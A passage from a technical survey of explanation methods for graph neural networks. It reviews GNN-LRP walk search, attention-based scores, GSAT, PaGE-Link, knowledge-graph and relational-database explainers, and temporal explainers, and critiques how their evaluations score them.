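| 16 | 394 | 8.7 |
| 64 | 165 | 18.4 |
| 128 | 128 | 29.6 |

With 128 clusters, computing the explanations was 24 times faster, although the formula predicts a speedup of only 128/29.6, or 4.3. Llorente and colleagues attribute the difference to running fewer steps of a slow Python loop, since the software for each pass is already highly optimised. For saliency with 16 clusters, the time fell from 28 seconds to 4 on Cora and from 401 seconds to 182 on PubMed.

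The sequential baseline in their analysis processes the whole graph for each node, which is wasteful because the computation graph of a typical Cora paper is only a small part of that graph. An explainer can instead extract many small computation graphs and place them side by side in one batch, as GNNShap does with its coalitions, which also prevents mixing. Partitioning is more attractive when computation graphs overlap heavily, because targets in the same cluster share one copy of their surroundings.

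Memory limits the number of clusters, so Llorente and colleagues also tried restoring only some of the border edges. With 128 clusters and no restored edges, the time fell to 25 seconds, but 76 per cent of the explanations contained a node whose score changed by more than 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1.

They state that full restoration gives exactly the same explanations as the sequential method. The reasoning is sound for saliency, but in their GNNExplainer results, 28 to 33 per cent of the explanations still contained a change of more than 0.5. GNNExplainer starts from random masks, so variation between runs may account for this. Repeating the sequential version with a new random seed would show how much of the change is due to chance.

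### Relevance propagation along walks

Layer-wise relevance propagation divides the output among the neurons of the previous layer in proportion to what each contributed, then repeats this layer by layer until it reaches the input. GNN-LRP, by Schnake and colleagues, applies the idea to graphs and scores the walks that relevance follows, where a walk is a sequence with one node per layer.

Let $H_{un}$ be the value of neuron $n$ at node $u$, $\Lambda_{uv}$ the weight of the edge from $u$ to $v$, and $W_{nn'}$ the learned weight from neuron $n$ to neuron $n'$ in the next layer. Xiong, Schnake and colleagues (2023), in *Relevant Walk Search for Explaining Graph Neural Networks*, write the share of $n'$'s relevance at $v$ that passes back to $n$ at $u$ as

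$$T_{un,\,vn'} = \frac{\Lambda_{uv}\, H_{un}\, W^{\uparrow}_{nn'}}{\sum_{u'',\,n''} \Lambda_{u''v}\, H_{u''n''}\, W^{\uparrow}_{n''n'}}$$

The denominator makes the shares add up to 1, so no relevance is lost. $W^{\uparrow}$ is $W + \gamma \max(0, W)$, which gives more weight to positive contributions when $\gamma$ is above zero. GNN-LRP scores a walk by multiplying the shares along it and summing the products over all neurons.

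In the three-edge example, a walk score can assign the whole 0.6 to c→a→t instead of splitting it between two edges. A walk may also stay at a node for a step, so the 0.2 from $b$ could be divided between b→b→t and b→t→t. But a single walk can't describe a joint effect of two branches that meet at the target. A walk also crosses at most as many edges as the network has layers, so no single walk in a three-layer network covers a ring of six bonds.

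### Finding the top walks

If a walk can take $d$ different steps from each node, including staying there, then a network with $L$ layers has $d^L$ walks that end at a given target. With $d = 5$, that is 625 walks for four layers and almost ten million for ten.

Xiong and colleagues find the highest-scoring walks without listing every walk. They use max-product search, which speech recognisers use to find the most probable sequence of sounds. Suppose two routes lead from the same neuron to the output, one with a product of 0.5 and the other with 0.3. Any earlier steps multiply both products by the same number, so the route with 0.3 can't be part of the best walk. The search therefore keeps one route per neuron and moves back a layer. With $M$ nodes and up to $N$ neurons per node, it takes time proportional to $L M^2 N^2$, which grows linearly with the depth $L$.

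Negative shares complicate this, because two of them multiply to a positive number, so a poor route can become the best one. The search ranks walks by absolute value and discards those with negative scores. To find the second-best walk, it groups the remaining walks by the layer where they first differ from the best one, then searches each group.

This procedure is exact for walks through individual neurons. But the score of a walk through nodes is the sum of the scores of many neuron walks, so ten neuron walks that score 0.1 each outweigh one that scores 0.5. The node-level version therefore has to approximate by treating the neurons of a node as if they all passed relevance back in the same proportions.

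| Method | BA-2motifs (s) | Infection (s) |
|---|---|---|
| Max-product search, top walk | 0.003 | 0.14 |
| Max-product search, top 1,000 walks | 2.6 | 86 |
| Integrated gradients on edges | 0.12 | 0.51 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.37 | 61 |
| GNN-LRP, all walks | 15.9 | more than $10^{11}$ (estimate) |

The version of Infection in this test simulates an epidemic among 1,000 people, and the GNN has four layers. The top five walks included the true chain of infection in 94 per cent of cases. For a mutagenic molecule, the top ten walks picked out an NH₂ group attached to a carbon ring, a known cause of mutagenicity. Scoring all the walks also revealed evidence against the prediction, which a list of top positive walks leaves out.

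The estimate that listing all walks on Infection would take over 3,000 years overstates the problem, because Xiong and colleagues count $M^{L+1}$ walks, including jumps between nodes with no edge between them, which all score zero. In the version of Infection that He and Mishne used, nodes have about four incoming edges on average, so only about 625 walks lead to a typical target. A program that follows only real edges could score them directly. Max-product search matters more for deep networks and for graphs with highly connected nodes.

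He and Mishne propose a variant for node-level walks that they describe as exact, but it can discard the best walk. It keeps only one route per node, the one that scores best for the node's whole vector. Suppose node $a$ has the vector (1, 1). Nodes $p$ and $q$ each supply half of the first entry, and $r$ supplies all of the second. Route X multiplies the first entry by 3 and the second by 0, while route Y multiplies the first by 0 and the second by 2. For the whole vector, X scores 3 and Y scores 2, so the algorithm keeps X. But the best single walk goes from $r$ along Y and scores 2, while the walks from $p$ and $q$ along X score 1.5 each.

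In practice, the variant recovered 99.1 per cent of the correct paths on Infection, compared with 91.1 per cent for the approximate search, in about the same time. However, the comparison used $\gamma = 0$, where Xiong and colleagues had already found their approximation inaccurate. They recommend larger values, and their approximation worked well in tests with $\gamma$ of at least 0.2.

### What access each method needs

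A team explaining its own network can use any of these methods, but an auditor who only receives predictions can't.

| Method | Access required |
|---|---|
| Kernel SHAP, SubgraphX | Outputs for altered graphs |
| Saliency, integrated gradients | Gradients |
| Grad-CAM | Gradients and final node vectors |
| CAM | Final node vectors and output weights |
| GNN-LRP | All weights and internal values |
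| Attention scores | Attention weights of every layer |
| GSAT | Control over training |

CAM, the predecessor of Grad-CAM, also restricts the design of the network. The network must average its final node vectors and then apply a single linear layer. GNN-LRP needs a propagation rule for every type of layer, so researchers may have to derive new rules before it can explain a network with a new design.

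### Attention weights as explanations

A graph attention network such as GAT computes a weight for each incoming message at a node, and the weights at each node sum to 1. The weights set how much of each message the node takes in, but they can be misleading as importance scores. A message with a large weight may have no effect on the output, and a node with a single neighbour may give it a large weight only because there is nothing else to attend to.

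*Concept Graph Convolutions* (2026) summarises a dispute among language researchers about whether attention explains a model's predictions. Jain and Wallace found that attention often didn't correlate with gradient-based importance, and that different attention weights could give the same prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied that the answer depends on the test.

On graphs, each edge has a separate weight in every layer, and most earlier work simply averaged them. Shin and colleagues show what the average misses. In a two-layer GAT, an edge into the target had a weight of 0.9 in the first layer and 0.25 in the second, for an average of 0.575. But what the target received in the first layer reaches its final vector only through its own self-loop in the second, which also had a weight of 0.25. Their method, GAtt, multiplies each weight by the later weights on the way to the target and adds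 up the results:

$$0.25 + 0.9 \times 0.25 = 0.475$$

To test both scores, they reduced the attention on one edge at a time and measured how much the probability of the predicted class fell. Across seven datasets and two depths, the correlation between this fall and the score in GAT was 0.05 to 0.37 for average attention and 0.69 to 0.88 for GAtt. In GATv2, even GAtt's correlation was only 0.03 to 0.27, which undercuts their conclusion that attention-based GNNs are "highly explainable".

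The test may be partly to blame, because it sets an edge's raw attention score to zero before the network converts raw scores into weights. If the raw score was negative, this increases the edge's weight instead of reducing it. GATv2 may be more prone to this error because, unlike GAT, it doesn't shrink negative raw scores towards zero.

GAtt also did better than averaging on the synthetic datasets. On Infection, its AUC for GAT was 0.998, compared with 0.879 for averaging. For GATv2, the AUCs were 0.863 and 0.472, so averaging was slightly worse than guessing.

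### GSAT's random edges

Miao, Liu and Li (2022), in *Interpretable and Generalizable Graph Learning via Stochastic Attention Mechanism*, designed a network whose attention decides which edges survive. GSAT (graph stochastic attention) classifies a graph in these steps:

1. A GNN computes a vector for every node.
2. A small neural network turns the vectors of each edge's two nodes into a probability $p$ of keeping that edge.
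3. During training, GSAT draws each edge at random with its probability, using a smooth approximation so that gradients can pass through.
4. The same GNN classifies the graph that remains.

Training minimises the classification error plus a penalty for each edge:

$$\beta\left(p \log\frac{p}{r} + (1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-r}\right)$$

The penalty is zero when $p = r$, and Miao and colleagues set $r$ to 0.7 by default. With $\beta = 1$, the penalty is 0.36 for an edge that is always kept and 1.20 for one that is always deleted. An irrelevant edge therefore tends to settle near 0.7, while an edge needed for the classification rises towards 1. The explanation consists of the edges with the highest probabilities. GSAT does not favour small or connected subgraphs, so it can select two separate NO₂ groups.

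GSAT, using a GIN, reached an AUC of 0.996 on MUTAG and 0.987 on BA-2motifs. GNNExplainer, applied to ordinary GINs, reached 0.620 and 0.674. Replacing the random draws with fixed weights equal to $p$ hurt the results more than any other change, which suggests that ordinary attention would not work as well.

Kakkad and colleagues warn that self-explaining networks often lose accuracy, but GSAT mostly avoids this loss. On a dataset of molecules tested against HIV, its classification AUC was 0.765, and the plain GIN's was 0.767. GSAT was more accurate than the GIN on graphs with misleading background patterns, although it sometimes lowered the accuracy of another architecture, PNA, on the same graphs.

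Miao and colleagues also prove that GSAT's ideal objective selects the right subgraph if that subgraph determines the label and the label determines the subgraph. Mutagenic molecules violate the second condition, because either NO₂ or NH₂ can make a molecule mutagenic.

Edges outside the explanation can still influence the prediction if they survive. If a graph has 100 irrelevant edges, each kept with probability $p = 0.7$, about 70 remain, give or take 5. If it has 60, about 42 remain. The classifier can therefore distinguish large graphs from small ones without raising any edge's probability, and the explanation wouldn't show that it had used graph size.

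A high AUC can't rule this out, since it measures agreement with known chemistry. On MUTAG, Miao and colleagues found that PGExplainer and GraphMask matched the chemistry best after 5 to 10 rounds of training and then got worse, even as their training loss kept falling. They interpret this as overfitting. The original networks may instead have used other patterns, which the explainers gradually found.

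### Do self-explaining networks use their own explanations?

Christiansen, Villadsen and colleagues tested three designs in *How Faithful are Self-Explainable GNNs?* (2023). For each explanation, they also scored a random subgraph of the same size. GISST learns importance scores with a penalty for using many edges and features. ProtGNN and PIGNN compare the input with learned prototypes that represent typical examples of each class, and explain a prediction by the part of the graph that matched. Fidelity here measures how often a change to the graph alters whether the prediction is correct.

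| Network and dataset | Fidelity-, explanation | Fidelity-, random | Fidelity+, explanation | Fidelity+, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGNN, BBBP | 0.07 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| GISST, BBBP | 0.29 | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| GISST, MUTAG | 0.31 | 0.41 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| ProtGNN, MUTAG | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.34 | 0.20 |
| PIGNN, BA-2motifs | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.50 |
| PIGNN, BAMultiShapes | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.54 |

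The PIGNN rows are for one of its two versions. GISST's explanations on BBBP were worse than random subgraphs by both measures. The most striking failure was PIGNN's on BA-2motifs. It classified every test graph correctly, but removing its explanation changed the result in only 1 per cent of cases, so the network must have been able to classify the graphs from what the explanation left out. Off-distribution inputs could explain why the explanations did badly when kept alone, but not why the network still worked without them.

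Christiansen and colleagues suggest that these networks may be faithful to their prototypes, but that translating a match with a prototype back into nodes and edges is inexact. Their results varied considerably between runs, and they didn't test GSAT. (They also describe the explanations as better at being necessary than sufficient, but their definitions and results imply the reverse.)

Even a network that works as designed can return an unfaithful explanation. *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* proves that for some tasks, a minimal subgraph that identifies the class has a faithfulness of zero. Redundant evidence can cause this. If a molecule has two NO₂ groups and either one is enough for the prediction, a minimal explanation contains only one. Changing that group never alters the prediction, so the explanation's necessity is zero, and so is its faithfulness, which is the harmonic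 mean of necessity and sufficiency.

A self-explaining network can be tested without a known correct explanation by running it again on its own explanation and checking whether it gives the same one. *Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It* (2026) measures the average difference between the two masks. Existing self-explaining networks don't reproduce their explanations exactly, but on datasets with known correct explanations, the scores change mainly for unimportant edges and stay fairly stable for important ones. A user who looks only at the highest-scoring edges would therefore see much the same explanation both times. But consistency doesn't guarantee faithfulness, since a network could select the same irrelevant subgraph twice while basing its prediction on something else, such as the number of nodes.

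## Knowledge graphs, relational databases and graphs that change over time

Most methods described so far treat all nodes alike and all edges alike. But in a shop's data, some nodes are customers and others are products or brands, and an edge may mean "bought" or "made by". A graph with several types of nodes or edges is called heterogeneous. Knowledge graphs are an example. They store facts as triples such as (insulin, treats, diabetes), and each relation, such as "treats", is a type of edge.

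GNNs for these graphs usually combine messages separately for each edge type, using different learned weights. A mask therefore needs an entry for each edge of each type. If an author both wrote and recommended a paper, two edges join the same two nodes, and a mask with one entry per pair of nodes could not remove one edge without the other. If an average replaces a masked node's features, it must be taken over nodes of the same type, because different types, such as customers and products, have different features.

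Hubs are common in such data. If a brand has 5,000 products, a two-layer network predicting something about one of them receives information from the other 4,999 through the brand's node. A list of those products would explain little. A path is often easier to understand, such as one showing that the customer bought a product of the same brand as the recommended one.

### PaGE-Link

PaGE-Link, by Zhang and colleagues, explains a predicted link between nodes $s$ and $t$ by a few short paths between them:

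1. It takes the computation graph of the two nodes and repeatedly removes every node with fewer than $k$ edges, except $s$ and $t$. What remains is the $k$-core.
2. It learns a soft mask for each edge type, as GNNExplainer does, so that the GNN still predicts the link.
3. At every step, it finds the five best paths under the current mask, then raises the weights of their edges and lowers the others.
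4. After training, it returns the best paths that fit within a limit on the number of edges.

The best paths are the shortest ones when the edge from $u$ to $v$ has the length

$$-\log \sigma(M_{uv}) + \log D_v$$

where $\sigma(M_{uv})$ is the edge's mask weight and $D_v$ is the number of edges at $v$. Neither term is ever negative, so Dijkstra's standard shortest-path algorithm works, and every extra edge or busy node makes a path less attractive.

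Zhang and colleagues give the example of vanilla ice cream recommended to someone who bought vanilla cookies. The two products share the attributes "vanilla" and "grocery". Suppose 20 products are vanilla and 1,000 are groceries. The grocery path is longer by $\log 50$, or 3.9, so PaGE-Link selects it only if the mask favours it by a factor of more than 50. Choosing the rarer attribute gives the customer a more informative answer, but if the GNN relies on "grocery", PaGE-Link is unlikely to show it.

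With $k = 2$, the pruning removes only dead ends, which can't lie on a path between $s$ and $t$. But with $k = 3$, it also removes a brand that has exactly two products, even though the path score would treat that brand as highly informative.

### Complexity and tests of PaGE-Link

Zhang and colleagues prove that paths become a negligible fraction of edge subsets as a random graph grows. For 20 nodes with half of all possible edges, their formulas give about 33 billion paths between two nodes and $4 \times 10^{28}$ edge subsets. The preference for short paths matters more in practice, because only about 43 of those paths have three edges or fewer.

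The time to explain one link is

$$O\big(|E_c| + |E_c^k|\,T\big)$$

where $E_c$ contains the edges of the computation graph, $E_c^k$ those of its $k$-core, and $T$ is the number of training steps. (This leaves out a logarithmic factor for Dijkstra's algorithm.) GNNExplainer takes $O(|E_c|\,T)$, so the saving depends on how many edges the pruning removes and whether training needs fewer steps. In a large random graph with seven edges per node, the 5-core still has 69 per cent of the edges. On ten synthetic graphs with 20 to 5,500 edges, the running time grew about linearly.

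To test accuracy, Zhang and colleagues added "likes" edges to a citation network and a synthetic shopping graph. They added an edge between two nodes only if a short path that avoided nodes with many edges already connected them, and counted up to five such paths as the correct explanation. They also adapted GNNExplainer and PGExplainer to handle typed edges.

| Measure | GNNExplainer | PGExplainer | PaGE-Link |
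|---|---|---|---|
| AUC, citations | 0.829 | 0.586 | 0.928 |
| AUC, shopping | 0.608 | 0.578 | 0.954 |
| Top 10 edges contain a correct path, citations | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.7% |
| Top 50 edges contain a correct path, citations | 0.2% | 0.0% | 19.4% |
| Top 50 edges contain a correct path, shopping | 0.8% | 3.2% | 70.5% |

The test strongly favours PaGE-Link, because the planted explanations have exactly the properties that its path score rewards. The low figures for ten edges show that a mask with a high AUC can still contain no complete path. However, these figures understate PaGE-Link's performance, because its final output is whole paths rather than the highest-weighted edges.

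In a survey with 340 responses, 79 per cent chose PaGE-Link's explanation over the other two. In one case, PaGE-Link linked an author to a recommended paper through specific topics such as "User profile" rather than through "Computer science". The respondents could judge which explanation was most convincing, but not whether the GNN had used the paths it showed.

*Is Meta-Path Attention an Explanation?* (2026) tested xPath, another method that searches for influential paths, on the heterogeneous network HAN, and it did only slightly better than random edges. On a scale of 100, xPath had a Fidelity+ of 2.8, compared with 2.2 for random edges and 10.4 for GNNShap. Plain gradients scored 32.2. They selected nodes, and removing a node removes more than removing an edge, but that explains little of the gap because random nodes scored only 3.8.

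### Deleting facts from the training data

Knowledge-graph completion predicts missing facts, such as the object of (France, located in, ?). The usual models, which are not GNNs, learn a vector for every entity and relation, then score a possible fact from the vectors of its three parts. Such a model doesn't use the graph when it makes a prediction, so there is no input graph to mask. A known fact can affect the prediction only through training, so measuring its effect exactly requires deleting it and retraining the model.

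Lonardi, Badreddine and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Post-hoc Explanations of Knowledge Graph Completions*, define the effect of deleting a set of facts $X$ as

$$\Psi(X) = R_{\text{retrained}} - R_{\text{original}}$$

where $R$ is the rank of the predicted entity among all candidates. A necessary explanation should have a large effect and contain few facts. These aims can conflict. If deleting one fact moves the answer from rank 1 to 16, and deleting two moves it to 31, neither explanation is better than the other. Lonardi and colleagues object that many studies compare only the effect and ignore the number of facts.

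Retraining makes even a small search expensive. There are 6,195 ways to choose up to four facts from 20. If retraining takes an hour, testing all of them takes 258 days for one prediction, whereas the same number of one-millisecond forward passes takes six seconds. Explainers therefore estimate the effect of a deletion and restrict the facts they consider:

| Method | Facts per explanation | Facts considered | How it estimates importance |
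|---|---|---|---|
| CRIAGE | 1 | Those with the predicted object | Taylor approximation |
| Data Poisoning | Fixed number | Those about the subject, or one step away | Taylor approximation |
| AnyBURL Explainer | 1 | Those with either entity | Logical rules found in the graph |
| Kelpie | Up to 4 | The 10 to 30 most promising about the subject | Partial retraining |

Kelpie, by Rossi and colleagues, learns a new vector for the subject without the deleted facts and keeps the rest of the model fixed. *KGExplainer* (2024) retrains somewhat more of the model. Starting from their original values, it retrains the vectors of the entities within two steps of the predicted fact. It freezes the vectors of their outer neighbours and of all relations so that the new vectors remain compatible with the old ones.

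These shortcuts assume that a deletion has mainly local effects. But all facts with the relation "located in", even those about distant countries, help to train the same relation vector. Freezing the relation vectors hides this influence. Full retraining, however, usually starts from random values, so the rank can change even when no fact is missing. Repeating the retraining would separate this random variation from the effect of the deletion, but it would take even more computation.

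Sufficient explanations are harder to test, because a model trained on only three facts would learn almost nothing. Kelpie instead adds the explanation's facts to other entities and measures whether the same prediction becomes more likely for them.

Some completion models are GNNs that take the graph as input, so masking works for them. Masking measures how the trained network uses a fact, while retraining measures what the model would have learned without it, so a fact could matter by one measure and not the other.

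### HiSE's separate surrogates

A meta-path is a sequence of relation types, such as paper–author–paper, which connects papers that share an author. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *HiSE*, fit one small surrogate for each meta-path and then combine them:

1. For each meta-path, HiSE builds a graph that joins two papers if such a path connects them.
2. It selects the papers near the target in that graph and records the class probabilities that the network gives them on the full, unaltered graph.
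3. It fits a linear formula with a Lasso penalty that predicts these probabilities from the papers' features.
4. It runs the network on each meta-path's graph alone and measures how far the predictions differ from those on the full graph.
5. It adds up the coefficients of the separate formulas, giving more weight to meta-paths whose predictions differ less.

If $D_k$ is the difference for meta-path $k$, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence and summed over all papers, the weight is

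$$w_k = \frac{e^{-D_k}}{\sum_j e^{-D_j}}$$

Summing over all papers makes these weights extreme. If two meta-paths differ by 0.01 per paper, the total difference over 5,000 papers is 50, and the worse one gets a weight of about $10^{-22}$. The weights are also the same for every target, although one paper's class may depend on its authors and another's on its journal.

Like GraphLIME, HiSE returns a list of features, with no nodes or edges, and can select a word that the network ignores. The published formula also averages the coefficients over all classes. A word that makes one class more likely must make others less likely, so positive and negative coefficients tend to cancel unless the software takes absolute values first.

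### HiSE's speed compared with HENCE-X

HENCE-X also explains heterogeneous GNNs, but it perturbs the input and searches for a set of features that the prediction depends on. Li and colleagues timed both methods on one RTX 4090 GPU. They explained 50 random nodes, repeated this ten times and averaged the time per node. They limited HENCE-X to 2,000 perturbed samples and 50 neighbours of each type. ACM and MAG are networks of academic papers.

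| Network and dataset | HENCE-X (s) | GNNExplainer (s) | HiSE (s) | HENCE-X time / HiSE time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HAN, ACM | 83.7 | 1.63 | 0.37 | 226 |
| HAN, MAG | 203.6 | 2.78 | 0.10 | 2,036 |
| MAGNN, ACM | 256.7 | 3.92 | 2.45 | 105 |
| MAGNN, MAG | 129.7 | 4.94 | 2.52 | 51 |
| HetSANN, ACM | 416.7 | 12.01 | 2.76 | 151 |
| HetSANN, MAG | 213.4 | 5.88 | 0.42 | 508 |
| HGT, ACM | 847.5 | 4.49 | 3.77 | 225 |
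| HGT, MAG | 367.7 | 4.36 | 0.74 | 497 |

The reported gain of two to three orders of magnitude holds in seven of the eight cases. HiSE is fast because it doesn't perturb anything for individual predictions. With two meta-paths, three forward passes can supply the network outputs for all its explanations. But HENCE-X can explain the influence of nodes and edges as well as features, so the two methods don't do the same job. HiSE was 1.2 to 28 times faster than GNNExplainer, often well short of the order of magnitude that Li and colleagues report.

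They measured fidelity by training ten new networks on only the 10 or 20 selected features and counting how often these networks reproduced the original prediction. HiSE scored highest in 13 of 16 cases, while HENCE-X scored below a random selection in seven. The limits on HENCE-X may have hurt its results. As with other tests that retrain the network, the scores may not reflect how the original network made its predictions.

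### From a database to a graph

A relational database consists of tables that refer to each other. In a shop's database, each row of the orders table might contain a customer number, which identifies a row in the customers table. A column of such references is a foreign key. *RelBench* (2024), a benchmark for deep learning on databases, turns each row into a node and each reference into an edge. The table determines the node's type, the foreign key determines the edge's type, and the other columns provide the node's features.

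The graph can be very large. RelBench's clinical trials database has about 5.5 million rows, but only 140 columns in 15 tables. Explaining a model by column rather than by row therefore reduces the number of parts from millions to 140. The explanation then describes what the model relies on across many predictions, not why it made a particular one.

Rissaki, Fountalis and colleagues (2025), in *Database Views as Explanations for Relational Deep Learning*, express explanations as database queries. A query can select columns, foreign-key links between tables, or groups of rows, such as electronics that cost less than 50. If an explanation includes none of a table's links, the whole table drops out. The best explanation $E$ minimises

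$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{dist}(M_D(s),\, M_{D'}(s))\big] + \lambda\,\mathrm{cost}(E)$$

where $M_D(s)$ is the model's prediction for row $s$ of database $D$, and $D'$ is a random variation of $D$ that leaves the selected parts unchanged. The cost is the number of columns, links or conditions in the query, and the first term is an average over all rows that receive a prediction.

The random variation has to suit the part being varied. For columns, the explainer shuffles values between rows. If one column is always twice another, shuffling them separately creates impossible rows, so shuffling both in the same order is needed to preserve the relationship.

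Shuffling doesn't work for foreign keys. If a model uses each customer's number of orders to predict whether they will return, shuffling the customer IDs in the orders table moves orders between customers but leaves each customer with as many as before. Rissaki and colleagues therefore replace each key with a random one.

The clinical database has $2^{140}$ possible sets of columns, so Rissaki and colleagues learn a soft mask with one weight per column, shared by all rows. A weight of 0.3 mixes 30 per cent of a value's internal vector with 70 per cent of the vector from a random row. Masks on links and on groups of rows work similarly. They report that learning masks was faster than their search methods that use only the model's outputs, and usually gave better explanations.

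Two invented tasks illustrate why both columns and links matter. In the first, a row is positive if at least three linked rows have a flag set. In the second, a row is positive if it has at least three linked rows, whatever they contain. The method selected the flag column and the link for the first task, but only the link for the second, where it found no important column. A ranking of columns alone could not explain how the second model made accurate predictions.

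*A Self-Explainable Heterogeneous GNN for Relational Deep Learning* (Ferrini, Longa and colleagues, 2024) builds the explanation into the network instead. The network learns which meta-paths are informative and can use totals over many occurrences of the same meta-path. Learning the informative meta-paths avoids trying every one or asking an expert to choose. Ten relations could give up to 1,000 meta-paths of length three.

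### Do column scores agree?

*A Comparative Study of Importance Attribution to Columns in Deep Learning* (Levi-Yosefi, Agmon and colleagues, 2026) compares the learned column mask with three other methods on eight prediction tasks from four databases. One method replaces a single column with a neutral value, such as its average, and measures the mean absolute change in the predictions. The other two estimate Shapley values, one by adding columns in random order and the other with kernel SHAP.

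Removing single columns was a median of 9.3 times faster than kernel SHAP, which was a median of 37 times faster than random orders. The three methods often ranked the columns similarly, especially when the model predicted a number, such as a racing driver's average finishing position, rather than a class. The learned mask often differed from all three and gave many columns the maximum score in the numerical tasks. This is reasonable for a method that looks for a sufficient set of columns rather than ranking them one by one.

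Levi-Yosefi and colleagues conclude that removing single columns can often replace Shapley values. But the method fails for redundant columns, such as date of birth and age.

They also prove that computing these Shapley values exactly is #P-hard even for a linear model, which means it is at least as hard as counting the solutions of an NP problem. Ordinary Shapley values for a linear model take only one multiplication per column, but these are harder to compute because they use absolute changes. If removing one column raises a prediction by 3 and removing another lowers it by 3, removing both gives an absolute change of 0, not 6, so the columns interact even though the model is linear.

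On some tasks, the two Shapley methods ranked columns differently. Both should approach the same values as the number of samples increases, so a more likely reason than the one Levi-Yosefi and colleagues give, that the methods estimate differently, is that one had not yet converged or that several columns were almost tied. For random orders, they stopped when the running average had stabilised, but each new sample changes a running average less, so it can look stable while it is still inaccurate.

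Replacing columns separately can also create combinations of values that the database could never contain, such as a 20-year-old applicant whose life stage is "retired". *RelShap* (2026) computes Shapley values only from combinations that satisfy constraints it extracts from the database. It explains models trained on a single table that combines the others, and can trace each row of that table back to the original rows.

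### GRExplainer and graphs that change over time

In many networks, the same two nodes interact repeatedly. Temporal GNNs receive either a series of snapshots of the graph or a stream of timestamped events. They often predict whether two nodes will interact at a given time, and an explanation consists of earlier interactions. Each event counts separately because, for example, a student's latest visit to a course page may matter more than the first.

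Li, Wang and Yan (2025), in *GRExplainer*, present a method for both kinds of input:

1. GRExplainer takes the neighbourhood of the predicted interaction and puts its nodes in order. For snapshots, it uses breadth-first search, which visits all nodes one step away, then those two steps away, and so on. For events, it uses the order of the timestamps.
2. For each node, it keeps only the links to the $M$ nodes before it in this order.
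3. A recurrent neural network, which processes the nodes in sequence, predicts which of these links belong in the explanation.
4. The temporal GNN runs on the resulting subgraph, and its output guides the training of the recurrent network. This repeats up to 50 times.

The training loss is meant to keep the subgraph small and its prediction close to the original prediction. But the printed formula subtracts the difference between the two predictions, so minimising the loss would increase that difference.

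To explain the event-based network TGAT, GRExplainer took up to 91.7 per cent less time than T-GNNExplainer, which uses Monte Carlo tree search, and up to 97.4 per cent less than TempME, which builds explanations from small recurring patterns. For TGN, another event-based network, it took up to 93.8 per cent less time than T-GNNExplainer and up to 98.5 per cent less than TempME, a 67-fold speed-up. On snapshots, GRExplainer took about as long as GNNExplainer.

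TempME's times include finding patterns and training a generator, which it can reuse for further predictions. GRExplainer trains again for each prediction, so its speed advantage should shrink as the number of predictions grows.

Li and colleagues attribute GRExplainer's speed to its $O(MN)$ running time, where $N$ is the number of nodes and $M$ is the size of the largest layer in the breadth-first search. They contrast this with methods whose running time depends on the number of edges. But if each node links to at most about $M$ earlier nodes, the graph can't have many more than $MN$ edges, so $MN$ grows at least as fast as the number of edges. A star with 1,000 outer nodes has only 1,000 edges, but its $MN$ is about a million. GRExplainer may still be faster than its competitors because they process the edges many times.

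The accuracy gains are less clear than the reported improvement of 35,440 per cent suggests. That figure compares a Fidelity+ of 1.777 with one of 0.005, and almost any score looks large beside a number so close to zero. The comparison also uses the best score at any explanation size. On two of the three snapshot datasets, GRExplainer and GNNExplainer were nearly equal by this measure. Li and colleagues also stopped training when the area under the fidelity curve stopped improving, then used the same area to compare the methods.

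For event streams, keeping only the previous $M$ nodes relies on important links joining nodes that are close together in the order, so a link between nodes that appear far apart in time can drop out before the explanation starts. Using the time order made GRExplainer 3.5 times faster for TGN on data from an online course, but had little effect on accuracy.

GRExplainer also assumes that all nodes have the same type, so it can't directly explain a temporal GNN on a database with dated rows, where both node types and times matter.

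## How explanations are tested and which results hold up

Researchers test explanations in two main ways. In a motif test, they plant a pattern in synthetic graphs, train a GNN to detect it, and measure how well each explanation matches the pattern. In a fidelity test, they change the graph according to the explanation and measure how the network's output changes. Fidelity tests don't require a known correct explanation, so they also work on real data.

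Tests that compare explanations with planted motifs and tests that perturb the graph can rank the same method very differently. Li, Geisler and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable Graph Neural Networks Under Fire*, found that integrated gradients matched planted motifs less well than random edges did. Nerini, Zaffaroni and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What Matters*, compared eight explainers by deleting edges and replacing features, and integrated gradients ranked first or close to first on every type of task. The two studies used different networks and datasets, so their results don't strictly contradict each other.

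### When the network doesn't use the whole motif

Himmelhuber, Joblin and colleagues (2021), in *Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations*, tested whether a GCN trained on BA-Shapes needs the whole planted house to classify a node correctly. Each node in this dataset is labelled as the top, shoulder or bottom of a house, or as outside any house. For left shoulder nodes, the GCN predicted the correct class in nearly all cases when given the complete house, and also when given only its triangular roof or only its square base.

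At least two smaller explanations are therefore just as valid as the house. The house has six edges and the triangle three, so an explainer that returned the triangle would find only half of the "correct" edges and score lower for giving a more concise answer.

The network may also have learned a different cue, such as recognising shoulder nodes by their three neighbours and ignoring the rest of the house. A faithful explainer would then return the three edges to those neighbours and again get half marks, while one that always returned the nearest house would get full marks without using the network.

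Li, Geisler and colleagues found that PGExplainer matched the motif about equally well for nodes that the GNN classified correctly and nodes that it misclassified. If the network had used the motif as intended, it would presumably have classified the second group correctly too. The match may therefore depend more on the shape of the graph than on how the network made its predictions.

Himmelhuber and colleagues propose testing several candidate motifs on the trained network and using the best one as the correct answer. This makes the answer depend on the network, but the method can only find motifs included among the candidates.

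*Evaluating Explainability for Graph Neural Networks* (2022) introduced ShapeGGen, a generator that produces more varied graphs and is designed to avoid known pitfalls such as redundant explanations. Existing explainers failed on these graphs when the correct explanation was large. The generator controls the data but not what a network learns from them.

### How the scoring can flatter an explainer

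Many motif tests report the AUC, which can be very high for a useless explanation because most edges are incorrect and easy to rank low. Suppose a graph has 6 correct edges and 1,000 incorrect ones, and an explainer ranks all the correct edges directly below 20 incorrect ones. The AUC is 0.98, even though none of the top six edges is correct.

The area under the precision–recall curve is stricter, because it depends on how many of the highest-ranked edges are correct. Himmelhuber and colleagues calculated both for GNNExplainer:

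| Target node | AUC | Area under precision–recall curve |
|---|---|---|
| Top of house | 0.98 | 0.69 |
| Shoulder | 0.98 | 0.51 |
| Bottom of house | 0.93 | 0.56 |
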